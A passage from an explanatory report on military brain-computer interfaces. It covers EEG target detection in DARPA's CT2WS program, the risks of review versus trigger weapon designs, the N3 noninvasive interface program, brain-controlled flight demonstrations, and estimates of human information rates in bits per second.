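DARPA's account does not report how well people did with a button and no EEG, although the data for such a test existed. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* (Waytowich, Lawhern and colleagues, 2016) describes recordings from the CT2WS project in which 15 people wore EEG caps and also pressed a button for every target. The researchers instead used the recordings to build a decoder that a new user would not have to calibrate. Mathan's team combined EEG with key presses and did not report how well the key presses worked alone.

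*Fuzzy Decision-Making Fuser (FDMF) for Integrating Human-Machine Autonomous (HMA) Systems* (Liu, Pal and colleagues, 2017) provides the missing comparison, though with everyday photographs. Seventeen people watched five pictures a second and pressed a button when they saw a target such as a chair or a door. The researchers calculated how well different combinations of EEG, button presses and computer vision could identify the targets. The scores use the same scale as the San Diego test, on which guessing gives 50 percent.

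| What the system used | Score |
|---|---|
| Button alone | 64.0% |
| EEG alone, with the best of three methods | 71.1% |
| EEG with all three methods, plus the button | 76.9% |
| Computer vision alone | 82.8% |
| EEG with all three methods, plus computer vision | 85.9% |
| Button plus computer vision | 89.0% |
| Button, computer vision and the best EEG method | 89.6% |

EEG alone scored higher than the button alone, and the two together scored higher than either. However, adding EEG to a system that already had computer vision and a button raised the score by at most 0.6 percentage points. Including all three EEG methods lowered the score slightly, to 88.7 percent. EEG would probably have a larger advantage at 12 pictures a second, because it would be harder for the computer to match each button press to a picture.

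*Exploring EEG for Object Detection and Retrieval* (2015) reports that EEG was as effective as clicking on images with a mouse when people had 100 seconds, but that the mouse was clearly better when they had 200. EEG therefore seems most useful when people must search many images very quickly and no good software can do it for them.

### After the prototypes

By the end of the analysts' program, three teams, led by Teledyne, Honeywell and Columbia University with the company Neuromatters, had installed prototypes at an NGA test facility. Seffers reported that the agency would decide which of them, "if any," to field. DARPA said in 2012 that CT2WS was moving to the Army's Night Vision Lab, but this does not mean that soldiers ever used it. Codon found that troops have widely adopted almost none of DARPA's neurotechnology, so neither system probably entered wide service.

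Computer vision has since removed much of the reason for detecting targets from brain signals. Sajda and colleagues wrote in 2010 that general-purpose computer vision was many years, if not decades, away, and that it made sense to use the human visual system in the meantime. The vision software in the 2017 comparison dated from 2008, yet it outperformed the EEG. By 2026, the US military was using Maven to propose targets in Iran.

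People may still do better than software with objects the software has not seen before. In one of the Columbia designs, meant for this case, a person browsed a sample of images, EEG was used to pick out the ones that interested them, and software then searched for similar images. But an analyst could also start such a search by clicking on a few examples, which takes seconds and doesn't require an EEG cap.

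Much current research on RSVP deals with problems that the DARPA programs left unsolved. One is that brain signals differ from person to person, so a system may need to learn each user's responses. *CSSSTN* (2025) describes an attempt to adapt one person's decoder to another, with new recordings from ten men. Li and colleagues worked on distinguishing between kinds of target, and say that existing methods do not yet perform well enough for practical use.

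The newest dataset, *EEGFaceSem* (2026), pairs EEG recordings with images for research on visual perception. Participants saw two images a second, a fifth of the rate Mathan's analysts managed, and silently noted the ones that matched a description. On average, their responses to targets stood out between 250 and 600 milliseconds after the image appeared. This confirms that the P300 is dependable. However, because nobody pressed a button, the recordings cannot show whether EEG works better than a button press.

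### Choosing an image or firing a weapon

Both DARPA programs used brain signals to choose images for a person to examine, but the military argument depends on a signal that can convey an order. To see the difference, suppose cameras photograph each of the 40 objects approaching the air base, and a screen shows the officer ten pictures a second, so that the officer sees them all in four seconds.

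In a review design, the objects that evoke a P300 go into a queue. The officer looks at each one again, checks what else is known about it, and approves or rejects a shot. In a trigger design, the battery fires at every object whose picture evokes a P300.

The officer decides very little in the trigger design, although it is far faster and its supporters could point out that a human looked at every target. The P300 shows only that a picture looked like what the officer was watching for, not that the officer had considered whether a friendly aircraft was nearby or wanted to fire at all. It can occur in someone who is only watching, whereas a movement signal at least comes from an attempt to act. The trigger design requires even less of the officer than the American delegation's example of poor judgment, in which an operator reflexively presses a button.

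A false alarm also has much worse consequences in a trigger design than in a review design. The San Diego system flagged about 18 percent of the clips that had no target. In a review design, the officer would take a second look at each of those clips, while a trigger design would fire a missile each time and possibly kill an aircrew. Even at the rate in the CT2WS tests, five false alarms an hour, a trigger design would fire at the wrong thing five times an hour.

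The signal is also poorly suited to a raid. The P300 is strongest for rare events, and in most of these experiments only a small share of the pictures contained targets. Marathe's team put at least two ordinary scenes after each target, because people who have just spotted one target often miss another that follows closely. If nearly all 40 objects are drones, the officer will see one target after another. The signal would be more useful for finding the one friendly aircraft among them, so the battery could hold fire on it. A false alarm could then let a drone through, but it would not cause the battery to shoot anyone down.

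The review design keeps a human decision between the brain signal and the weapon, but only for the images the system selects. The San Diego system missed 11 percent of the helipads, and an analyst who trusted the map might never look at those places again. In a satellite search, the analyst could miss a missile site this way. At the air base, a missed drone would reach its target unless the officer had time to check the objects the system had set aside.

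A mixed design would send only the uncertain cases to a person. Marathe and colleagues simulated this for labeling images and found that it improved accuracy, but they assumed that people with unlimited time make no mistakes. On a weapon, this design would leave confident errors uncorrected, because an unarmed man who happened to evoke a strong brain response would be marked as a target without a person reviewing the case.

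The review design can save a commander time. By Mathan's figures, it cuts the search of a 200-square-kilometer image from about 22 minutes to four, not counting pauses and checks. The analyst could spend some of the time saved studying what the search found, but commanders may demand more targets instead, as Israeli officers said their commanders did with Lavender. A very accurate system also makes automation bias more likely, which supervisors could test for by slipping harmless images into the queue and counting how many the reviewer approves.

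## Whether a device without surgery can read the brain well enough

The braking and image-search experiments used EEG caps, and many of their weaknesses came from the faint signal. DARPA's N3 program tried to replace the cap with a wearable device almost as precise as an implant. By 2024, one of its six teams had identified a promising new brain signal but had not yet shown that it could record this signal through a person's scalp and skull. DARPA now lists the program as complete, without saying what it achieved.

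### Why N3 ruled out surgery

When DARPA launched N3, it said that implants were "not appropriate for able-bodied people." Because surgery is risky, only volunteers with a medical need had received them. Even in 2024, only about 50 people had ever had an implanted BCI, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*. (APL is the university's Applied Physics Laboratory, which led one of the N3 teams.)

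One of these volunteers, Ian Burkhart, could not move his hands or legs after a diving accident. MIT Technology Review's *The US military is trying to read minds* (2019) reports that doctors implanted a Utah array, a tiny bed of spikes, in his brain in 2014. It measured the electric field at 96 places, 30,000 times a second. Burkhart went to the laboratory several times a week for over a year to train the software. A computer could then identify which hand movement he intended and stimulate his forearm muscles to make it, so he could pick up a bottle and empty it.

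Burkhart regained some use of his hand, whereas a healthy drone operator would gain only a fraction of a second.

### What the skull does to a signal

The skull is less than a centimeter thick, but it blurs electricity, light and sound. Electric currents from active brain cells spread out as they pass through bone and skin, so each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of signals from a wide area. Because neighboring electrodes pick up almost the same mixture, adding more electrodes helps only up to a point.

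Suppose two patches of brain a millimeter apart each produce 10 microvolts at the nearest electrode, and software can tell them apart only by a difference of 0.2 microvolts. If the background noise is 20 microvolts, the software would have to average 10,000 recordings to reduce the noise to that size. At 50 milliseconds per recording, that takes more than eight minutes. A cap with many electrodes would do better, but the example shows why reading the brain both precisely and quickly from outside the head is so hard.

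Near-infrared light can pass through bone, but tissue scatters it. *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* (Scholl, Bar-Kochba and colleagues, 2021) explains that most of the light scatters too many times to form an image. This light can still show how much the tissue absorbed, which reveals the oxygen level in the blood. A small share of the light comes through with little or no scattering and carries usable information about the tissue it passed through, but it is hard to separate from the rest.

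Optical methods that measure blood oxygen are poorly suited to tracking quick decisions. The blood response peaks three to five seconds after the brain activity that causes it, and these methods can locate it only to within about a cubic centimeter. The N3 program required a resolution of one cubic millimeter in 50 milliseconds, so the methods were about 1,000 times too coarse by volume and at least 60 times too slow. Emondi, the program's manager, told AFCEA that the 50-millisecond limit had also ruled out functional MRI, another method that measures blood oxygen.

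Magnetic fields pass through the skull more easily than electrical signals do. But the brain's magnetic fields are very weak, and sensors that can detect them also pick up magnetic interference from their surroundings. Scholl and colleagues add that existing magnetic scanners are too big and expensive for everyday use.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted a portable device that could read from and write to 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimeters of brain tissue in 50 milliseconds. That volume equals a cube about 2.5 millimeters on a side. A user could wear several devices to reach different parts of the brain.

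Independent channels are a demanding requirement because each one must respond only to its own patch of tissue. An EEG cap with 64 electrodes provides far fewer than 64 separate signals. DARPA thought EEG offered "nowhere near the precision" that people working outside a laboratory would need, so a somewhat better cap would not have met the program's aims.

The 50 milliseconds cover reading and writing together, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. They do not include the time a person takes to see a target and think about it. If reading alone took all 50, it would use up more than a third of the 130 milliseconds that brain signals saved in the Berlin braking experiment.

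Even a device that met this specification would be less precise than Burkhart's implant. A cubic millimeter of brain contains thousands of neurons, while one electrode in a Utah array can pick up a few neurons or even just one. The array also has six times as many channels. DARPA still described N3's precision as rivaling that of implants. That description better fits the stricter target Emondi set for teams that put something inside the body, "50 microns cubed" per channel. If he meant a cube 50 microns on a side, its volume would be 1/8,000 of a cubic millimeter, and it would hold only a few neurons.

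The program was to last four years. In the first year, teams had to show that they could read from and write to brain tissue. Emondi said they would work with living slices of animal brain, though IEEE Spectrum reported that they had to read and write through the skull. Teams that succeeded would get 18 months to combine the parts into a working device and test it on live animals. The third phase included tests on people, and DARPA wanted the program to end with someone using a two-way device for a military task, such as working with drones.

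MIT Technology Review put the cost at $104 million, and Codon put it at at least $125 million. A DARPA spokesperson declined to give IEEE Spectrum a figure. Two teams reported grants of $19.48 million and $18 million. Six grants of about that size would total roughly $112 million, so both published figures are plausible.

### Six ways through the skull

The table shows what each team planned in 2019, according to DARPA and IEEE Spectrum.

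| Team leader | Reading from the brain | Writing to the brain | What enters the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle, a nonprofit research company | Particles turn neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles turn magnetic signals into electrical ones | Injected particles |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Light, guided by ultrasound | Electric fields that overlap inside the brain | Light, sound and electric fields |
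| Johns Hopkins APL | Laser light that detects tiny changes in brain tissue | Not part of DARPA's description | Light |
| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Not part of DARPA's description | Ultrasound and magnetic fields that together create small currents | Sound and magnetic fields |
| Rice University | Light scattered by active tissue | Magnetic fields that act on genetically altered neurons | Genetic instructions carried by a virus, and light |
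| Teledyne Scientific | Small sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields | Focused ultrasound | Sound |

In DARPA's descriptions, two of the projects worked in only one direction. PARC's would only write to the brain, so an officer could not have used it to send orders. APL's would only read, although Johns Hopkins APL's *Operating at the Speed of Thought* describes a two-way interface as the team's goal. A link that only reads might be enough for an officer with an ordinary screen, since the military argument depends mainly on getting commands out faster.

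DARPA called the Battelle and Rice approaches "minutely invasive," a term it coined for devices that enter the body without surgery. Emondi pictured service members putting on a headset before a mission and taking it off afterward. The four approaches that stay outside the body fit that picture, but a soldier could not remove a genetic change after a mission. Emondi expected safety approval to take much longer for the approaches that put something in the body.

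Carnegie Mellon's method of writing to the brain can work but falls short of what a soldier would need. It builds on earlier work at MIT, where researchers applied two rapidly alternating electric signals of slightly different frequencies to the outside of the skull. If one alternates 2,000 times a second and the other 2,010 times, they drift in and out of step ten times a second where they overlap. The researchers found that neurons deep in the brain responded to this slower rhythm, while those near the surface did not respond to the fast signals.

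In 2019 the Carnegie Mellon team was still collecting baseline measurements from a slice of mouse brain, and planned to add a material that imitates the human skull. A 2025 study by the team's leader, Pulkit Grover, and a colleague found that the method can inhibit neural activity. But Carnegie Mellon University also reported that the method strongly tends to stimulate shallow parts of the brain, which the overlapping signals were supposed to avoid. A device meant to show an officer one drone could therefore disturb other parts of the brain too.

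### Battelle's injected particles

Battelle proposed to put a tiny translator next to the neurons, so that the skull would matter less. Each particle has a magnetic core inside a shell that produces electricity under pressure, and thousands of them would fit across the width of a human hair. The system was supposed to work like this:

1. Someone injects the particles into the bloodstream.
2. A magnet outside the head guides them to the chosen part of the brain.
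3. To write, a device outside the head applies a magnetic field. The core presses on the shell, which produces a small current that stimulates nearby neurons.
4. To read, the process runs in reverse. A neuron's electrical signal makes the particle give off a magnetic one, and the device outside the head detects it.

Battelle (2020) announced that its team had met several of the program's first-phase targets, including precise reading from and writing to neurons. Sakhrat Khizroev, who was in charge of making the particles, said the team had shown it could convert energy between magnetic and electric fields in both directions and activate neurons without contact. Battelle did not specify in the announcement which animal's neurons the team used or how many channels worked at once. Khizroev's aim for the second phase was "faultless multi-channel performance," which suggests that several channels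 did not yet work reliably together.

The second phase concentrated on writing to the brain. Writing is probably easier than reading, because engineers can strengthen the magnetic field they apply from outside the head but not the signal a neuron produces. A commander who wants to send orders faster, though, needs a device that reads the brain. Human tests were to begin only if the work reached the third phase.

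### Johns Hopkins APL's moving tissue

Brain tissue moves only tens of nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) when neurons fire. The APL team wanted to use this movement instead of the electrical signal.

To detect the tissue movement that neurons cause, the team shines a laser on the tissue and records the returning light with a camera that captures its phase, meaning where each wave is in its cycle, as well as its brightness. If the tissue moves toward the camera, the light travels a slightly shorter distance and its waves arrive slightly earlier in their cycle. This reveals movements much smaller than the wavelength of the light. But the brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, so the team had to separate those movements from the ones caused by neurons.

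The method is easily fast enough. By 2019 the team had recorded a mouse's brain activity ten milliseconds after the mouse flicked a whisker, and had detected activity in exposed tissue within ten microseconds. MIT Technology Review reported that the next challenge was to do this through the skull.

That year Johns Hopkins APL planned a series of demonstrations in which a person would use the device to control a prosthetic limb, then a drone swarm, and finally a system in a real-world cyber defense scenario. Two years later the team had made successful measurements in rodents and was preparing to test people. Scholl and colleagues wrote that earlier studies of this kind of optical signal had produced contradictory results, and that it was still not entirely clear which biological process caused the signal.

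The 2024 announcement settles some of that doubt. After several years of tests, the team was satisfied that the tissue did move when neurons fired. David Blodgett, the project's leader, said there were two challenges in building a noninvasive device. The team's result addressed the first, which was to find a signal that shows when and where neurons are active. The second was to record that signal through the scalp and skull.

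This is a scientific advance, because nobody can build a sensor for a signal until they know it is there. But all three planned demonstrations depended on solving the second challenge. The skull removes most of the unscattered light the method needs, and a soldier's head would move far more than the tissue does. Blodgett acknowledged in 2019 that noninvasive methods might never detect single neurons, though he thought they could make up for this by covering the whole brain.

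### How N3 ended

DARPA's page on N3 now reads "This program is now complete." The page gives no results, and a program can be complete just because its contracts have run out. Codon found that DARPA does not keep its project pages up to date, and the agency said it was too busy to do so. The lack of results on the page is therefore weak evidence of either failure or secret success.

Most, and perhaps all, of the teams got past the first phase. Magnetics Magazine's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface* (2021) reported that DARPA had funded all six for the second phase, although it lists the same teams as the original 2019 announcement. Battelle confirmed its own funding. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers look to Rice University for nonsurgical brain interfaces to control weapons* (2020) reported that Rice received a $9.8 million order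 in November 2020, which is also consistent with Rice having advanced.

The evidence for human tests is weaker. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh had agreed to run them, according to the McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *the new wave of brain computer interface technology*. Much later, Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* quoted an update saying, "Now in Phase 3, the team has initiated testing on human subjects." Geo News did not name the team or say where the update came from, and it called N3 a secret program even though DARPA had announced it in press releases. If the update is genuine, at least one team began testing people, but the tests could have been anything from a safety check to flying a drone.

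Neither of two later DARPA research calls is an obvious successor to a program for commanding machines. *Neural Evidence Aggregation Tool (NEAT)*, from 2022, sought ways to use preconscious brain signals to determine what people believe to be true. *Reengineering Enabling Sleep Transitions in Operationally Restrictive Environments (RESTORE)*, from 2025, was about controlling the phases of sleep to improve thinking.

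### From the laboratory to the soldier

Even a successful N3 device might never have reached a command center. The best-documented example of what can go wrong is a memory implant that DARPA began funding in 2009. Ted Berger of the University of Southern California and his colleagues spent six years building it and testing it in rats and primates, then ran out of money before human trials. Elon Musk gave them a million dollars to continue. In 2018 the team showed that the implant improved people's scores on certain memory tasks by more than a third, and researchers eventually tested it in over 40 patients with epilepsy.

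Codon counts this among DARPA's most successful neurotechnology projects. Yet a company that licensed some of the technology dropped it after about a year. Dong Song, one of the researchers, told Codon that DARPA invests in risky research but leaves once the technology matures. The project also used temporary electrodes that doctors remove after two weeks, so a lasting product would have needed new hardware and new approvals.

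DARPA has a poor record of getting neurotechnology to the troops, partly because many of the projects were designed for patients rather than healthy soldiers. That does not excuse its record with veterans, since some of the prosthetic arms were meant for them. N3 was supposed to do better by designing for healthy users from the start and involving regulators early. A military service or a company would still have had to pay to turn a prototype into equipment that works every day.

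### Ultrasound and headphones in 2026

Researchers have since made progress with ultrasound, which can follow changes in the brain's blood supply. Bone blocks and distorts the sound, so in adults the method had barely worked through an intact skull without an injected contrast agent. *Towards Transcranial Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through the Adult Skull* (Vienneau, Weeks and colleagues, 2026) describes measuring the volume of blood in the brain without one in 13 healthy adults, by using specially coded pulses, holding the head steady and filtering out the background. The volunteers alternated between breathing normally and holding their breath, and the ultrasound signals closely followed both the breathing task and changes in the oxygen level of their blood.

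Holding one's breath changes blood flow in much of the brain, so it is far easier to detect than imagining a hand movement, which causes only a small local change. Like other blood measurements, the ultrasound signal also lags brain activity by several seconds. On the frigate, the gun would probably have fired on the friendly jet before an ultrasound helmet registered the officer's decision to stop it.

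Grover's newer work has moved toward treating patients. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Discover New Minimally Invasive Method for Deep Brain Stimulation*, from March 2025, presents DeepFocus as an outpatient treatment for conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress. DeepFocus stimulates the brain rather than reading it, and it is minimally invasive, so it would not give a healthy officer a quicker way to send an order.

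The US military is also trying out simpler devices. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the Air Force and Neurable, a consumer neurotechnology company, were studying whether headphones with electrodes could track service members' mental fitness. The project costs $1.2 million, about 1 percent of the lower estimate for N3. The headphones can take several minutes to detect tiredness, instead of having to pick out an order from a few cubic millimeters of brain in a twentieth of a second, and an occasional mistake does little harm.

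## Flying aircraft and drones by brain signals: how much command gets through

A headset that detects tiredness has to convey very little information, but an order to a drone must at least specify where to go. In most demonstrations of brain-controlled flight, a person has controlled one to four aspects, such as turning or climbing, while software or fixed settings handled the rest. The best implants now carry more information per second than a joystick or a mouse, but speech carries still more. The people who have directed the largest drone swarms used no brain signals.

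### Rolling a simulator with a flickering light

US Air Force researchers were trying to steer by EEG before 1990. *Brain Actuated Control of a Roll Axis Tracking Simulator* (Junker, Schnurer and colleagues, 1989) describes a cab that could only roll left or right. Lights in the cab flickered, and electrodes at the back of the volunteer's head measured how strongly the brain responded at one chosen frequency between 13 and 20 cycles a second. Volunteers learned to roll the cab by strengthening or weakening that response. They were better at changing the response than at holding it steady, so the cab responded to changes.

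Each volunteer needed about two sessions of introduction and seven of practice to control a single movement. They also switched the brain control on and off by hand. The study had only begun collecting data. Its one early finding was that volunteers felt they gained control sooner in a moving cab than others had in a stationary one. The researchers planned to compare brain control with a hand controller but had no results yet.

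### Flying with implants

In February 2015, DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, told a Washington conference that a paralyzed woman had flown a simulated F-35 fighter with her brain signals. *This Woman Flew an F-35 Simulator with Her Mind* (McGarry, 2015) identifies her as Jan Scheuermann, who had received two implants to control a robotic arm and had never been a pilot. Prabhakar said Scheuermann thought about "controlling the airplane directly" rather than about moving a joystick.

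The published study is more modest than the news reports. Kryger, Wester and colleagues (2017), in *Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface*, spent six sessions adjusting the aircraft, the view and the controls until they found a combination that worked. They judged success by watching whether Scheuermann could hold a course, perform maneuvers on request and avoid dives, spins and crashes. By the end she could fly both a jet and a propeller plane. According to a later paper on implants, she controlled two dimensions of movement at constant thrust and flew through 10 of 11 closely spaced rings, on a nearly straight path. The study shows that brain signals for moving an arm can also steer an aircraft, but not that they do so faster than a pilot's hand, because nobody flew the same course with a stick for comparison.

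DARPA went further in September 2018, when Justin Sanchez announced that one person's brain signals could command three simulated aircraft at once. Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018) compared this to a telepathic conversation with the aircraft. The pilot was Nathan Copeland, a paralyzed man with four electrode arrays implanted in his brain. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Revolutionizing Prosthetics*, two were in the motor cortex and two in the part of the brain that senses touch.

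According to a DARPA spokesman quoted in *The U.S. Military Is Working on Mind-Control for Drones* (Axe, 2018), Copeland steered the lead aircraft up, down and sideways through hoops in the middle of a screen. He also corrected the sideways course of two support aircraft, which had their own hoops. When an aircraft detected an obstacle, the implant gave him a physical sensation. This signal carried little information, though it could be a useful alarm. Neither article gives a success rate, so it is hard to tell how well he controlled the three aircraft together.

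*A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, January 2025) describes the most capable flight. The participant was a 69-year-old man with 192 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. He tried to move his paralyzed fingers, and software turned the attempts into movements of a virtual hand. The virtual thumb moved a simulated quadcopter forward, backward, left or right. The index and middle fingers together controlled its height, and the other two fingers turned it.

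He completed a winding course 12 times, in 222 seconds on average. In a freer test, he flew through 28 randomly placed rings in ten minutes. He could combine movements and vary his speed, so the flying was much more like ordinary piloting than the earlier flights. The fingers still interfered with one another. He said that when he pulled down with his little finger, the others sometimes followed, and the drone went down and to the left instead of just left.

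Because implants require surgery, EEG flights are a better guide to what a healthy officer could do today.

### Flying quadcopters with a cap

*Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* (Doud, Lucas and colleagues, 2011) reported that three people at the University of Minnesota learned to fly a virtual helicopter by EEG. Two years later, the same laboratory trained five people to steer a real quadcopter by imagining hand movements while they watched video from its camera (Lafleur, Cassady and colleagues, 2013, *Quadcopter control in three-dimensional space using a noninvasive motor imagery-based brain-computer interface*). According to the University of Minnesota, imagining moving the right hand turned the drone right, the left hand turned it left, and both hands made it climb. The drone moved forward by itself at a preset speed.

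The best participants reached up to 90.5 percent of their valid targets, at an average of 0.69 meters a second, about half of walking pace. Willsey's team cites a more revealing result from this experiment, a direct comparison of brain and hand control on the same task. In four minutes, people using EEG flew through 3.1 rings, while people using a keyboard flew through 12, almost four times as many.

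Willsey and colleagues also calculate that their implant was more than six times as good as EEG, based on their participant passing 18 rings in under three minutes. That comparison is much rougher because it sets one man's best run in a simulator against other people's flights with a real drone on a different course.

Designers can give a pilot using EEG more commands by combining several kinds of signal. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Quadcopter Flight Control Using a Non-invasive Multi-Modal Brain Computer Interface*, had participants imagine movements to fly forward to the left or right, and look at flickering lights to rise or fall. Participants blinked to switch between the two modes while the drone hovered. This way of switching would not suit most fighter jets, because they cannot hover.

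Researchers in Munich had seven people fly simulated airplanes using EEG, according to Vice's *Brain-Controlled Flight Is a Thing Now*. Brain control gives the pilot no physical feedback, and General Aviation News (2014) reported that the team was looking for another way to warn pilots who pushed the aircraft too hard. Fricke, one of the researchers, called the method "pure signal processing" and said mind reading was not possible.

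The person and the software divided the work differently in each demonstration:

| Demonstration | Sensor | What the person controlled | What software or fixed settings handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junker and colleagues | EEG | Roll to the left or right | The cab had no other movement |
| Kryger and colleagues | Implants | Two dimensions of steering | Thrust |
| Copeland's three aircraft | Implants | Height and sideways position of the leader, sideways position of the others | The remaining movements |
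| Lafleur and colleagues | EEG | Turns and height | Forward speed and balance |
| Duan and colleagues | EEG and blinks | Left or right, or up or down, in separate modes | Hovering and balance |
| Willsey and colleagues | Implants | Direction, speed, height and turning | Balance |

None of these pilots had to decide whether something was a threat or whether to attack it. They steered along routes or toward targets that the researchers had set.

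Brain control of an aircraft is less impressive the more the aircraft does by itself. Moore, an editor at the American pilots' association AOPA, points out that entering a destination into a flight computer is very different from replacing the stick and rudder. A noisy brain signal is poorly suited to the constant, precise corrections needed to steer by hand. Choosing a destination takes only an occasional selection, which a knob or keyboard handles well.

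### Counting the bits in a command

To compare such different systems, researchers convert performance into bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a user chooses among N commands and the computer identifies the right one with probability P, each selection carries this many bits:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information each choice would carry if the system made no mistakes, and the other two subtract what is lost to mistakes. Suppose an officer can tell a drone to go left, right, up or down, and the computer identifies the command correctly 90 percent of the time. The first term is 2 bits, the second subtracts 0.14 and the third subtracts 0.49, which leaves about 1.37 bits. With one choice every two seconds, the information transfer rate is 0.69 bits a second. At 25 percent accuracy, the same as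 guessing, the formula gives zero.

The formula assumes that all commands are equally likely and that every wrong command is equally likely to replace the right one. It also treats a mistake as lost information, which is reasonable for typing, where the user can delete a wrong letter, but ignores the harm a wrong command might do to someone on the ground.

A designer could require the officer to select each command twice and start again if the selections differed. If the errors are independent, a command that gets through would be right 99.6 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, but sending a command would take 4.9 seconds on average instead of two. The officer at the air base has only five seconds for each of the 40 drones, so sending the order would take up almost all of that time.

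### Laboratory records and practical use

The fastest EEG systems use flickering lights. In 2018 a team reported one that let people choose among 40 characters, one every 0.8 seconds, with about 90 percent accuracy, which is 325 bits a minute, or 5.4 a second. In 2025 Ming, Pei and colleagues raised the record to 473 bits a minute, or 7.9 a second (*High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

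The researchers marked five points on each of 40 flickering squares, which made 200 possible targets. Looking at a different point on the same square produces a slightly different pattern of brain signals across the back of the head. An ordinary electrode cap blurs these patterns together, so the researchers used a much denser one and recorded from 66 places over the visual areas of the brain.

A red marker showed the ten people who set the record which target to look at, half a second before each measurement of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so they did not have to choose. They kept their heads still on a chin and forehead rest, and the researchers tailored the set of targets to each person. The record therefore measures how quickly a computer can identify where someone is looking. If a commander needed one extra second to decide on a target and find it on the screen, the rate would fall from 7.9 bits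 a second to about 3.4. Since the user selects by looking, an eye-tracking camera could probably do much of the same job without an electrode cap.

Record rates for implants also have caveats. After practice, the man who flew the simulated quadcopter reached 2.6 bits a second in a separate test of finger control. In 2024 the implant company Neuralink reported 8.0 bits a second from its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who moved a cursor to squares on a grid. Some of the implant's threads had earlier pulled out of his brain, and his performance had fallen until engineers changed the software.

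Getting an implant to work outside the laboratory is a separate problem. Most research participants have been connected to their computers by cables, with experts on hand. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* describes a trial in which transmitters replaced the cables of a 192-electrode implant, making home use possible. Two people with paralysis selected items on a screen at equivalent rates with and without the cables. This is progress for patients, though more in convenience than in speed.

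| Method | Bits per second | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Four EEG commands | 0.69 | The worked example above |
| Joystick | About 2 | Typical result in pointing tests |
| Implant, finger movements | 2.6 | Willsey and colleagues, one man after practice |
| Typing at 40 words a minute | About 3.3 | Estimate, at one bit per character |
| Mouse | 4 to 5 | Typical result in pointing tests |
| EEG record, 2025 | 7.9 | Ming and colleagues, with targets marked for the user |
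| Implant, cursor on a grid | 8.0 | Neuralink, one man, 2024 |
| Speech at 150 words a minute | About 12.5 | Estimate, at one bit per character |

The typing and speech figures use one bit per character because English is so predictable that each letter adds little information. The table therefore overstates EEG's performance relative to typing and speech, because the EEG rate counts every target as equally likely. The 2018 system's 5.4 bits a second amounted to 75 characters a minute, or about 15 English words if every character was right. An ordinary typist produces 40 words a minute and a speaker 150.

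Battelle's *Mind-Controlled Drones and Robots* (2020) presented N3 as a way for troops to communicate with drones and cyber defenses more quickly than by voice or keyboard. Nothing in the table supports that claim for a healthy person sending a message. Ming and colleagues, who hold the EEG record, write that BCIs remain far from matching keyboards and touchscreens. A BCI might still start a very short command sooner, or help an officer whose hands are full in a room too loud for speech.

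More electrodes should improve implants, though with diminishing returns. Willsey and colleagues found that their signal quality rose roughly with the number of electrodes to the power of 0.34 to 0.43. By that rule, ten times as many electrodes would multiply signal quality by only 2.2 to 2.7. But a better signal can matter a great deal. They note that speech-decoding implants got 23.8 percent of words wrong with 128 electrodes and between 2.5 and 9.8 percent with 256.

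### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech suggest that people may have little more to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimated the information rate of many human activities, including typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that it was usually around 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that for typing the estimate counts the choice of key, which changes the text, but not how hard the key is pressed, even though pressing harder changes what the muscles and nerves do. A typist working at 120 words a minute produces ten characters a second, or 10 bits a second at one bit per character.

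A better neural link would help if commanders have many more decisions ready than their hands or voice can express. It would add little if the limit is how fast they can think, which Zheng and Meister consider more likely. They suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink implant with a huge number of electrodes might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

A paralyzed person who cannot speak is clearly limited by the channel for getting commands out of the brain. But a healthy officer who talks at 150 words a minute is already near the rate that Zheng and Meister found for human behavior, about 10 bits per second.

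The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the estimate of 10 bits a second is too low, because it leaves out the rapid control that keeps the body balanced and moving. This omission matters more for a pilot, who makes continuous small corrections, than for a commander, who chooses where forces go and what they may attack.

Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people who acted through ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that never reaches the hands or mouth. Jiang thinks a vastly faster stream is unlikely, and gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube, who makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn. The fingers, the spinal cord, practiced habits and the cube's own mechanism do the rest, so a slow series of choices can produce very complicated behavior.

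Jiang also draws on evolution. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but their main rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, perhaps because the muscles they control still work at about the same speed. If the brain evolved to match the body's speed, it would have had little use for plans that ran hundreds of times faster. This argument is indirect. Better evidence would come from a BCI user who made free choices, without markers to follow, and kept up a rate well above that of a fast speaker, but nobody appears to have done this.

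The military argument could still hold under a limit of 10 bits a second. An order to stop firing needs one bit at most, so a commander could send it in a tenth of a second at that rate. But the limit undermines the hope that a brain link would let one person direct every member of a swarm.

### One person and more than a hundred robots

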